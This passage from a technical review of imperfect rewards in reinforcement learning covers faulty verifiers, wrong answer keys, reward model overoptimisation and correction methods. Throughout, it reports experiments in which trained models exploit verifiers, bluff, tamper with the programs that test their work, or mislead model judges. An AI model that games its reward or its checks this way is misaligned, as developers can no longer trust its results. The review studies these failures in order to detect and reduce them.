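| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |
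| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus whether they were common or rare, because they spread along with correct answers. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. When the phrase was "reason step by", for example, the model kept repeating its instructions instead of solving the problem. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage mostly disappeared, and training went almost as well as with a perfect verifier.

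The rare phrases disappeared even though the model had early chances to earn the false reward for using them. If a phrase appears in 5.9% of answers, about 22% of groups of four contain it at least once, or about 14 of the 64 groups in the first step. Li and colleagues offer a possible reason for the disappearance. When two answers to a question earn the same reward, a policy-gradient update favours the more common one, so correct answers may displace a rare error before it can spread.

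### Why the initial error rate is a poor guide

In one of the arithmetic experiments, a verifier that made fewer errors at the start led to worse results, especially for OLMo. Egashira and colleagues narrowed the range of accepted near misses to only the half above the right answer, or only the half below it. Errors on both sides roughly balance, but a one-sided range probably teaches the model to guess too high or too low.

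A verifier that ruins one model's training can also leave another's unharmed. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the verifier were perfect. The effect also depends on how reliably the error occurs. When the verifier accepted "python" answers only half the time, the models did not learn to exploit the error, and training was only slightly delayed.

Youden's J cannot predict such changes because it measures the verifier's errors on the answers the model gives now. If 1% of wrong answers contain the trigger, J is 0.99 and the verifier looks almost perfect. If training spreads the trigger to every wrong answer, J falls to 0.

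Two reward schemes that initially give the same average reward can have opposite effects on a model's honesty. In *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), a model had to decide whether a conclusion follows from a set of facts and rules. It could earn a fixed reward by claiming, without proof, that the conclusion follows, or a larger reward by showing that it doesn't. When the conclusion didn't follow, the claim was a bluff that always earned its reward, while an honest attempt earned its reward only if the demonstration was valid. The researchers set the rewards so that honest attempts initially earned 5% less on average than bluffs. In all four runs, the model first bluffed more, then got better at giving valid demonstrations and recovered, ending 68% to 85% honest. In four control runs, honest answers were rewarded at random, with the same initial average, so getting better at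 demonstrations didn't increase the reward. All four ended in bluffing. An exploitable error may therefore do less harm if the model can learn the real task quickly enough.

Some tests before training are more informative than an error rate. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked a request. They could compute exactly which of ten features mattered. One of their faulty verifiers checked that the cited features were enough to determine the decision, but not that all of them were needed. The model learned to pad its explanations with unnecessary features, citing about eight in a case where three mattered. The verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true score to 0.871.

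Before training, they had measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations, and whether it scored explanations too high or too low on average. These measurements, together with a short trial run, predicted the kind of failure but not reliably its size. Among verifiers with the same rate of wrong preferences, those that scored too high did about 2.3 times as much damage. But the test required the exact true reward, which isn't available for most tasks.

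### Correct answers that earn nothing

An agent can also learn to avoid a systematic false negative. When Egashira and colleagues made the verifier reject correct answers written in a common mathematical format, the models stopped using that format and then learned almost normally.

In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Its false negative rate started close to 1, far higher than the initial false positive rate of many triggers that caused collapse. This only delayed training, because Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo learned to write English that the language detector misclassified.

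Reward errors can also interact. When the verifier rejected English answers and accepted wrong answers containing "Certainly", Qwen switched to Chinese and so rarely wrote that word. Qwen's training was only delayed, while OLMo's collapsed.

The agent can escape these false negatives because they depend on how it answers. If the verifier rejects every answer in a whole domain, such as geometry, changing the format or language doesn't help. Every answer in a group then gets a reward of 0, so the agent learns nothing from that domain. Egashira and colleagues argue that training on such a domain can at best lead to a plateau. The agent could still improve there if skills from other domains carry over.

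### Wrong labels from the model's own mistakes

A verifier that checks answers perfectly still gives wrong rewards if its answer key is wrong. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026), the key for some problems was a wrong answer that Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself had generated. Earlier research had used such labels and reported little harm, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong labels were correct. They removed these and trained the same model with GRPO on the remaining 12,769 problems.

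Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose, from 1.5 points below clean training with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points below with 100%. The model trained only on wrong labels did no better than one rewarded just for putting its answer in the required box. It beat the untrained model when each had one try per problem, but solved fewer problems when each had several.

A plausible mistake makes a harmful label because the model is likely to make the same mistake. Suppose the right answer is 12, and the model answers 12 in 30% of attempts, 15 in 50% and something else in 20%. If the answer key lists 15, the verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts five-sevenths of the wrong ones. For this question, J is −0.71, so training makes the model worse at it, even if most other labels are right.

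The model also earns these rewards easily, because it already tends to give the answers in the key. Its average reward was 149% higher with wrong labels than with clean ones. Entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choices are, fell faster and was 9% lower on average. The model's answers also became shorter. Zhu and Kang describe a loop in which the model becomes more confident in its old mistakes and explores fewer alternatives.

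But this can't be the whole explanation, because random-number labels lowered accuracy even more, to between 6.7 and 27.8 points below the untrained model, even though the model would almost never have given those numbers before training. One plausible reason is that labels taken from the model's own mistakes at least reward finished, well-formatted answers, while random numbers reward almost nothing.

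Zhu and Kang then tried five improved training algorithms on data with 50% wrong labels:

| Algorithm | Main change to GRPO |
|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | Does not divide by the group's standard deviation |
| TIS | Corrects for differences between the system that writes answers and the one that learns from them |
| PGFC | Corrects the update for known error rates |
| DAPO | Skips groups with equal rewards and loosens the upper clipping limit |
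| SAPO | Adapts the clipping to each update |

None of these methods beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with clean labels. They change the size or stability of updates, but a wrong label causes the wrong answer to be rewarded instead of the right one. PGFC was even given the true share of wrong labels, but it treats errors as random, while here the error is the same every time the question comes up. Skipping groups with equal rewards doesn't help either, because it keeps the groups in which the model gives both the right answer and the wrong answer listed in the key.

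Ordinary human mistakes did similar damage. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found errors in 372. Five larger models scored between 5.7 and 12.1 points lower when trained on the uncorrected examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

A model that learns to write a planted trigger word such as "python" gets a false reward on every question. A wrong label rewards one particular answer to one question, so there is no single trick to learn. This probably explains why even 100% wrong labels lower accuracy by about 10 points instead of eliminating nearly all of it. But wrong labels all reward reasoning mistakes that the model already tends to make, so training can strengthen a faulty method that the model also uses on other problems.

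### Errors in real verifiers and judges

The errors in an ordinary verifier are unintentional, so whether they do harm depends on whether the model finds them, which is partly a matter of chance. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment from *AdvJudge-Zero* in which ten runs used the same mathematics problems and the same language-model judge. In five of them, the model found outputs that the judge wrongly accepted, and training collapsed.

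Earlier training can make a model more likely to discover how to trigger reward errors. In *Countdown-Code*, which Gupta and Joshi also summarise, models could alter the program that tested their work. Only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. Another six first trained on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of these six models began to cheat within 100 steps, and their true reward collapsed.

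A verifier that is more accurate on a fixed set of answers can be easier to exploit. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that rule-based mathematics checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected about 14% of correct ones. They added a language model to recheck the rejected answers, which raised the best average score from 55.0 to 57.3. Fine-tuning a verifier for this job made it more accurate in tests, but the model being trained learned to exploit it, and the best score was only 55.6. According to Gupta and Joshi, the verifier's rewards diverged from those of a stronger judge at about step 450. Another verifier, which gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning, showed no sign of being exploited.

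Even an exact program can check the wrong thing. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), models had to find a rule that explains why some trains go east and others west, such as "trains with a red car go east". The verifier checked only that the answer sorted the given trains correctly, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a model in the same way except for the verifier. The copy trained with the original verifier increasingly gave answers that passed without stating a general rule. This barely happened with the copy whose verifier also renamed the trains, which makes a list useless but leaves a real rule valid.

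They also found such shortcuts in several released models trained with verifiers, but not in the tested models without such training. The two groups differ in many other ways, so the controlled training is better evidence of the cause. Of the 498 shortcuts, 458 were in the harder half of the tasks, which fits the idea that models exploit false rewards most when true rewards are hard to earn.

Judges that grade open-ended answers against a list of criteria have similar problems. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a weak judge agreed with a panel of stronger models on 76% to 82% of criteria. When models trained on medical questions with this judge, the share of newly credited criteria that did not deserve credit rose from about 39% to about 64%. Models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Quality peaked at step 200 with the weak judge,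 while a model trained with a stronger judge was still improving at the end of training.

How soon a model finds a judge's bias seems to depend on how closely the bias is tied to the task. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the true reward plus a bias and random noise. Gupta and Joshi report that models exploited six of the eight biases planted in that study, after between 68 and 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. Biases less closely tied to the task took longer to find. Agents that use software tools can find such errors too. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to write increasingly complicated text that led a model judge to accept wrong actions, until the researchers added a check on the text's style.

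Some natural errors do little harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compared incomplete software tests, which accepted some wrong programs, with stricter ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, the incomplete tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20, and false rewards did not become more common over 800 steps. Li and colleagues suggest this is because each set of tests missed different mistakes, so the model had no single mistake to repeat across tasks. They have not tested this explanation on a large model.

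A developer who sees only the rewards cannot tell a harmless run from a harmful one. Moya and colleagues prove this for a verifier that accepts every correct answer. Suppose two tasks have the same prompts and verifier, but all the accepted answers are correct in the first task and some are wrong in the second. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so the model goes through the same updates and leaves the same kind of training record. More data of this kind would not help, because the developer needs other information about which answers are correct.

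## How a reward model loses accuracy as the agent changes

The faults in the last experiments were there from the start, and training taught the models to trigger them. A reward model can also become less accurate without a planted fault or any change to its parameters. Its accuracy depends on the behaviour it has to score, and training the agent changes that behaviour. Statisticians call such a change in the data a distribution shift.

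### The loop between reward and behaviour

Training on a learned reward shifts the data in a particular direction:

1. The agent acts, and people compare clips of what it does.
2. The reward model learns from those comparisons, so it is most accurate on behaviour like the current policy's.
3. The agent trains on the learned reward and takes high-scoring actions more often.
4. Its new habits lead to states that were rare or missing in the clips, where the comparisons barely constrain the scores. Some scores are too high and others too low.
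5. The agent returns to the states whose scores are too high and avoids the others, so the errors it meets are mostly overestimates.

If people keep comparing new clips, they can correct these scores. If they stop, the agent keeps moving towards the overestimates.

Suppose the office has two regions, a shelf of ferns and a lobby with a dark slate floor. Watering a fern earns a true reward of 0.70 on average, and the reward model gives it 0.72. Pouring water on the slate earns 0, but the reward model mistakes the slate for wet soil and gives 0.90. The policy that supplied the clips almost never poured in the lobby.

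| | Policy that supplied the clips | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pours on the ferns | 99% | 10% |
| Share of pours in the lobby | 1% | 90% |
| Average learned reward | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Average true reward | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Average error | 0.03 | 0.81 |

Both columns use the same reward model. A developer who tested it on fresh clips from the first policy would find an average error of 0.03 and might well consider it safe to train on.

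### When a low average error is enough

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved two general results about regret, the gap in true return between the best policy and the policy that the learned reward produces. If every action in every state has some probability of appearing in the data, a low enough average error in the learned reward guarantees low regret. But for any fixed average error, however small, some data distributions allow a reward model with that error to produce a very bad policy. This can happen when the bad policy's behaviour rarely appears in the data.

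The two results fit together because "low enough" depends on the data. Take an agent that makes a single choice. Let ε be the average error on the data, and let d be the share of the data that comes from the rarest option. Each option's error counts towards the average in proportion to its share, so the errors of any two options add up to at most ε/d. The agent prefers a worse option only if the two errors together cover the true gap between that option and the best one. Therefore

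$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{d}$$

In the office, ε is 0.029 and d is 0.01, so the limit on regret is 2.9. This is uninformative because no reward there exceeds 1. The actual regret of always pouring in the lobby is 0.70. If half the clips had come from the lobby, the same average error would have limited the regret to 0.06. With 1% of clips from the lobby, a limit of 0.1 would require an average error of 0.001.

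Fluri and colleagues also show that regularisation, such as a KL penalty, does not remove the problem. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy for the learned reward multiplies each option's original share by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the office example, the robot pours in the lobby 6% of the time at β = 0.1, and its true reward falls only from 0.69 to 0.66. At β = 0.03, it pours there 80% of the time and its true reward falls to 0.14. A strong penalty therefore protects the ferns, but it would equally discourage a rare behaviour that deserved its high score.

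### A frozen reward in Atari

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine games without showing them the score. In most runs, a program with access to the score compared clips of play, so there were no human mistakes in the comparisons. They trained the reward model and the agent together, with up to 6,800 comparisons spread over the training.

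The researchers then took the reward model from the most successful run in each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it for 50 million steps. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. The learned reward rose sharply as the agent found loopholes, while the game score plummeted. These reward and score curves each follow one agent through training.

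In Montezuma's Revenge, the reward learned from the program's comparisons matched the true score well on the behaviour of the agent that trained alongside it. Checking the reward on that agent's behaviour could not reveal loopholes the agent never used.

While the annotator was still comparing clips, Ibarz and colleagues saw the problem only temporarily. The game score sometimes dropped as the learned reward rose, especially when some comparisons were wrong. Once the new behaviour was common enough to appear in the clips, the annotator could mark it as bad, and the reward model adjusted.

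### The overoptimisation curve

The Atari experiment showed that training too long on a fixed reward can do harm, but not how much training causes that harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels.

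The smaller reward models were then used to train a language model with PPO, without a KL penalty, and for best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the language model stays unchanged and writes n answers, and the one with the highest learned score is submitted. With both methods, the true reward first rose and then fell.

The researchers measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy, which is 0 when the two assign the same probabilities and grows as they differ. With d as the square root of the divergence, the true reward followed

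$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α measures the early gain from optimising the learned reward, and β measures how quickly errors offset that gain as d grows. For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

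Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave a higher true reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty made training settle sooner, much as stopping early would, but did not raise the true reward reached at a given divergence. The researchers warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

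Part of the gap between learned and true reward comes from selecting high-scoring answers. Suppose the learned score is the true reward plus an independent random error, both normally distributed. If the errors vary as much as the true rewards do, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better than average. Choosing higher scores would still raise the true reward, but more slowly than the scores rise. Gao and colleagues point out that such errors cannot explain the fall in true reward. Some errors must be of another kind, such as ones that grow as the scores become extreme.

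The same curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on comparisons. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also described how often GPT-4 preferred the trained models' answers, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Penalising long answers did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

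### How much training the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They imagine a large set of possible answers whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of these answers relevant. The policy starts out knowing nothing about the rewards, learns from M comparisons, and may move a KL divergence of at most K. Its average gain in true reward then satisfies

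$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The minimum includes a limit in K because a policy that has barely changed cannot favour good answers very strongly. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about the rest, so at best the policy picks the best of those 2pM answers. The best of N normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log N) above the average, which gives the limit in M with N = 2pM.

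With σ = 1, p = 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, the data limit is 3.9. Ten times as many comparisons raise it to only 4.5. The formula also suggests that the divergence reached in training should grow roughly as log(pM). If the divergence is smaller, the policy misses some of the available gain, and if it is larger, the policy risks exploiting errors.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons and a suitable reward model can come within a constant factor of the limit, even when the comparisons are noisy. However, their limit levels off as K grows and does not fall, so it can explain why further optimisation stops helping but not why it starts to hurt. Whether it hurts depends on the errors of the particular reward model.

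Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each, they recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n sampling reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. The table shows how well different growth rules fitted these peaks for the smallest reward model. A score of 1 is a perfect fit.

| Peak true reward grows with | Fit (R²) |
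|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The returns from more data clearly diminish quickly, but for this model the experiment cannot distinguish between the first two rules. For the two larger reward models, √(log M) fitted significantly better when the comparisons were noise-free. The researchers added comparisons only by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the results do not show the effect of more comparisons per prompt.

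These results come from comparing separately trained reward models, without training a policy on any of them. The two methods tested, best-of-n sampling and reweighting existing answers, are limited to answers the original model already gives. Reinforcement learning can make the model write answers it would almost never have written before, so the rule may not hold for reinforcement learning.

### Training a new agent on an old reward

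McKinney and colleagues focused on the frozen-reward test. They call the agent that learns alongside the reward model the sampler, because its behaviour supplies the clips. The relearner is a new agent that starts with random parameters and trains on the finished, frozen reward. If the reward model has captured the task, the relearner should do about as well as the sampler.

The main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Its true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for large movements. A program with access to this reward made 2,000 noisy comparisons of 50-step clips over 50 rounds. The researchers varied only the sampler's total practice during those rounds, from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each amount of practice, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five relearners on each finished reward, for a total of 50 relearners per amount.

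More training made the samplers better but the relearners worse. With 8 million steps, the sampler became skilled early, so most clips showed fast running. With 1 million, the clips ranged from poor running to good. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model from the longer run learns to tell good running from slightly better running but gives poor guidance to an untrained agent, whose movements hardly appear in the clips. The sampler avoids this problem because, when it was untrained, the reward model was learning from clips of similar movements.

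The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. A direct test would keep the sampler's practice the same and change only the mix of clips. The effect also did not appear in a 10 × 10 grid where the agent had to reach one corner. There, the learned reward moved further from the true one after about 400,000 steps of practice, but the relearners did not get noticeably worse. The researchers suggest that in such a small world the sampler either finds the best policy or fails completely, which leaves little room for a gradual decline.

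Another test shows how a wrong score in an unfamiliar region makes relearning fail. The agent moves on a 20 × 20 grid, divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap, and earns reward by staying in the inside room. Samplers soon stayed there, so few clips showed the outside room. A single reward network sometimes scored a spot outside higher than any spot inside. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing.

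McKinney and colleagues then averaged the normalised scores of five reward networks, each trained on a different resample of the comparisons. In 20 runs, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler, while the samplers did about as well as before. As with the novel plants in the watering grid, averaging shrank the false high scores. The researchers computed each relearner's policy directly from the frozen reward instead of training it by trial and error, so the failures with a single network came from the reward, not from poor exploration.

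### Repairing a reward and using it again

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) later had more success with relearning in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They start from a reward function that a person has written and learn a correction to it. In one of their tasks, an agent has to water tomatoes, but the written reward also counts them as watered when the agent steps on a sprinkler square that makes them look wet. The other tasks are setting pandemic restrictions, controlling automated cars on a motorway and giving insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes.

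In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, which may be quite poor. If the written reward already ranks the two behaviours correctly, the method discourages changes to it. If the ranking is wrong, the method is biased toward lowering the worse behaviour's score rather than raising the better one's. It weakens both biases in later rounds. This design targets overestimates, the errors an agent learns to exploit.

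The researchers then trained new policies on the repaired rewards, with different random seeds, in the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks. The new policies came close to the best achievable result in all three. When training continued well past the number of steps used during the repair, performance held steady in the traffic task, improved in the pandemic task and eventually deteriorated in the glucose task.

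The repaired rewards may transfer better than McKinney and colleagues' because the written function gives fairly sensible scores even for behaviour that nobody has compared, whereas a reward learned from scratch has no written function to rely on. Consistent with this explanation, the repair method did not reach near-optimal performance in the tomato task when it started from a random network instead of a written reward. But the two studies used different tasks and algorithms, so the comparison between them is loose.

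Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that the trained policy is at least as good as the reference policy once it stops changing from one round to the next. The proof assumes error-free comparisons of every possible pair of attempts by the two policies, and a repaired reward that agrees with all of them. It doesn't cover behaviour that nobody has compared, which longer training can produce and may have produced in the glucose task. The researchers recommend training a new policy for only as many steps as the repair used.

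### Verifiers and stronger models

Language models used as verifiers can also lose accuracy as the model they judge improves, because its mistakes change. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's solutions without an answer key. They measured the true negative rate, the share of wrong solutions that the verifier rejects. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Its false positive rate was therefore 32% for the weaker model and 83% for the stronger one. Even if it accepted every correct solution by the stronger model, its Youden's J would be only 0.17.

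This result compares different models rather than one model during training. The verifier also belongs to the same family as the stronger model, so it may share some of that model's blind spots. But for nearly all the verifiers, the true negative rate was lower for stronger solvers in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Harder problems cannot explain the difference, because the comparison used problems that every solver got wrong at least once.

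The likely cause is that stronger models make different kinds of mistakes. Weaker models often contradict themselves, which a verifier can notice without solving the problem. Stronger models tend to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. Zhou and colleagues had another language model look for obvious slips, and it found fewer in the solutions of stronger models.

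A verifier can have a higher false positive rate on a stronger model and still give it fewer false rewards, because the stronger model makes fewer mistakes. Suppose the weaker model gets 60% of its answers wrong and the stronger one 20%. At the measured rates, the verifier would wrongly accept 19% of all answers from the weaker model and 17% of all answers from the stronger one. The stronger model's remaining mistakes would still be hard to remove, because the verifier rewards most of them.

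Harder problems cause a different error, in which verifiers reject correct solutions. This often happened because they worked out their own answer, got it wrong and marked the solution down for not matching it. Gupta and Joshi report a false negative rate of 49.0% on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. A developer who moves an improving model on to harder problems could therefore face more errors of both kinds.

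Evidence from single training runs is scarcer. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which the model answered each question many times and its most common answer counted as correct. Within about 260 steps, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48, while the average reward kept rising.

Another study they summarise suggests how this happens. It used the model's most common answer to each question as the answer key. At the start of training, only 37% of these keys were right, but 92% of the rewards were. When the key was wrong, most of the model's other answers were also wrong but didn't match it, so they correctly received no reward. As training makes the model repeat its most common answer, more of its wrong answers match the wrong key and are rewarded. If every answer matched, the rewards would be right only as often as the key.

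In that run, the source of the reward changed along with the agent. The weak medical judge in the rubric experiments stayed the same, yet a growing share of the new credit it gave was undeserved. A stronger judge showed no such trend, so a fixed judge does not always become less accurate as the model improves. But even after training with the stronger judge, judges that did not see the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The stronger judge applied the rubric's criteria more accurately, but those criteria left out things that made an answer good.

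## Which remedies work against which reward errors

Developers can adjust rewards to account for known error rates, buy better labels, discourage unfamiliar behaviour or widen the training data. Each remedy assumes something about the errors. Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested almost every remedy for verifier errors against only one kind of error.

### Correcting rewards for known error rates

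If a verifier's errors are random and the developer knows how often they occur, a short formula removes their average effect. Let r be the true reward (0 or 1) and r̃ the observed one. A wrong output earns the false positive rate on average, and a correct one earns 1 minus the false negative rate, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] = \text{FP rate} + (1 - \text{FP rate} - \text{FN rate})\, r$$

Solving for r gives the corrected reward:

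$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \text{FP rate}}{1 - \text{FP rate} - \text{FN rate}}$$

The denominator is Youden's J, which is 0.6 with 10% false positives and 30% false negatives. An observed 1 therefore becomes 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and an observed 0 becomes −0.1/0.6 = −0.167. The verifier accepts 70% of correct outputs, so the average corrected reward for a correct output is 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.167 = 1. It accepts 10% of wrong outputs, so the average for a wrong output is 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.167 = 0. The corrected reward is therefore unbiased, although no individual value equals the true reward.

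This can matter a lot when the agent controls how long an episode lasts. Suppose the office verifier marks every step with these error rates, the discount factor is 0.9, and watering the fern on the fifth step ends the episode. Without the correction, wandering forever earns 0.1 per step and is worth 1.0. Going to the fern is worth only 0.80, because the false rewards stop when the episode ends. With the correction, wandering is worth 0 and going to the fern is worth 0.656.

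The formula fails when a change in the agent's behaviour changes the error rates. Suppose the robot learns a new kind of wrong output that the verifier accepts 50% of the time. With the old rates in the formula, that output earns 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.167 = 0.667 on average instead of 0. Correct outputs still earn 1, so the robot still has some reason to prefer them. But if the verifier accepts the new output more than 70% of the time, it earns more than a correct one. The correction can't make correct outputs earn more again, because it applies the same formula to every reward.

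### Why GRPO cancels a uniform correction

A uniform correction subtracts one number from every reward and divides by another, and GRPO's normalisation undoes both steps. If one of four answers in a group passes, its advantage before correction is +1.73. The corrected rewards are 1.5 for the passing answer and −0.167 for each of the others. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.72, so the passing answer's advantage is still +1.73.

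*Noise-corrected GRPO* gives two ways to avoid dividing by a standard deviation inflated by verifier errors. One is to use Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and the other is to divide by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation. To get this estimate, the method subtracts the variance due to verifier errors from the variance of the corrected rewards, then takes the square root. In a small group the result of the subtraction can be negative, so the method sets a floor.

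Even with Dr. GRPO, a correction that uses the same error rates for every prompt mostly just rescales the update. Subtracting the group average removes the false positive term, leaving only the division by J. At J = 0.6, the reward's part of the update grows by two-thirds while any KL penalty stays the same. A developer could get the same update by raising the learning rate and weakening the penalty.

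The correction has a larger effect when error rates differ between tasks. If J is 0.9 for ferns and 0.3 for cactuses, uncorrected training learns three times as strongly from the ferns. Correcting each task's rewards with its own J removes this imbalance, but also amplifies the random errors in the cactus rewards.

### What the correction has achieved

El Mansouri and colleagues tested the correction in *Noise-corrected GRPO* on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. These are some of their Dr. GRPO results, in per cent of problems solved:

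| Model | Source of errors | FP, FN rates | Uncorrected | Corrected | Clean rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Random flips | 10%, 20% | 69.40 | 71.17 | 74.33 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Random flips | 40%, 50% | 48.38 | 56.34 | 74.33 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Random flips | 10%, 20% | 59.84 | 71.04 | 65.69 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 2%, 39% | 52.52 | 59.21 | – |

The correction helped in every row. In the third row, it also beat training on clean rewards by more than 5 points, which an unbiased estimate of the clean reward shouldn't do. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation.

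Chance is another possible explanation, and their GRPO results suggest that its effect can be large. GRPO with a uniform correction and its ordinary normalisation should train exactly like uncorrected GRPO, but it scored 3.65 points lower with one real reward model and 0.76 points higher with another. The full correction, with the adjusted standard deviation, beat uncorrected GRPO by 2.65 and 2.81 points. Both gains are smaller than the 3.65-point difference, which should have been zero.

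The error rates must also be estimated. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training problems and created wrong answers by changing numbers in correct ones. For GSM8K this gave 747 correct and 747 wrong answers, enough to estimate J to within about 0.11 with 95% confidence. Estimating J to within 10% of its value requires a sample that grows with 1/J². Their formula gives about 2,400 answers of each kind at J = 0.6 and about 22,000 at J = 0.2. But wrong answers made by changing numbers may be easier to spot than a trained policy's mistakes, in which case the measured false positive rate would be too low however large the sample.

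Cai, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two corrections. The backward correction is the formula above. The forward correction needs only the false negative rate, which a developer can re-estimate throughout training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small second verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the false negatives depended on the answer's format. With real verifiers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points. Both corrections come after GRPO's normalisation, so the normalisation can't cancel them.

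Neither group has tested its method against false positives that the policy can learn to trigger. The forward correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys, where the errors were not random.

### Computer-use agents with a model as judge

A computer-use agent carries out instructions by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Few desktop programs report whether a task is done, so *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) used a vision-language model to decide. The model, Qwen2-VL-7B, was given only the instruction and the final screenshot.

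El Mansouri and colleagues' correction follows *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2020) by Wang, Liu and Li. That method lists the probability of observing each reward level for each true level, so it also covers rewards with more than two levels. Given good estimates of these probabilities, standard algorithms can still find the best policy. El Mansouri and colleagues also work out how large each GRPO update should be.

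Sumyk and Kosovan wrote 7,560 tasks for macOS, Windows and Linux. They used a third of the tasks to measure the judge's error rates on each operating system. They used the rest, along with task descriptions from three other datasets, to train an existing agent, UI-TARS, with PPO. The table gives success rates on three separate benchmarks.

| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
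|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| One agent, raw rewards | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| One agent, corrected rewards | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Separate agents, raw rewards | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Separate agents, corrected rewards | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

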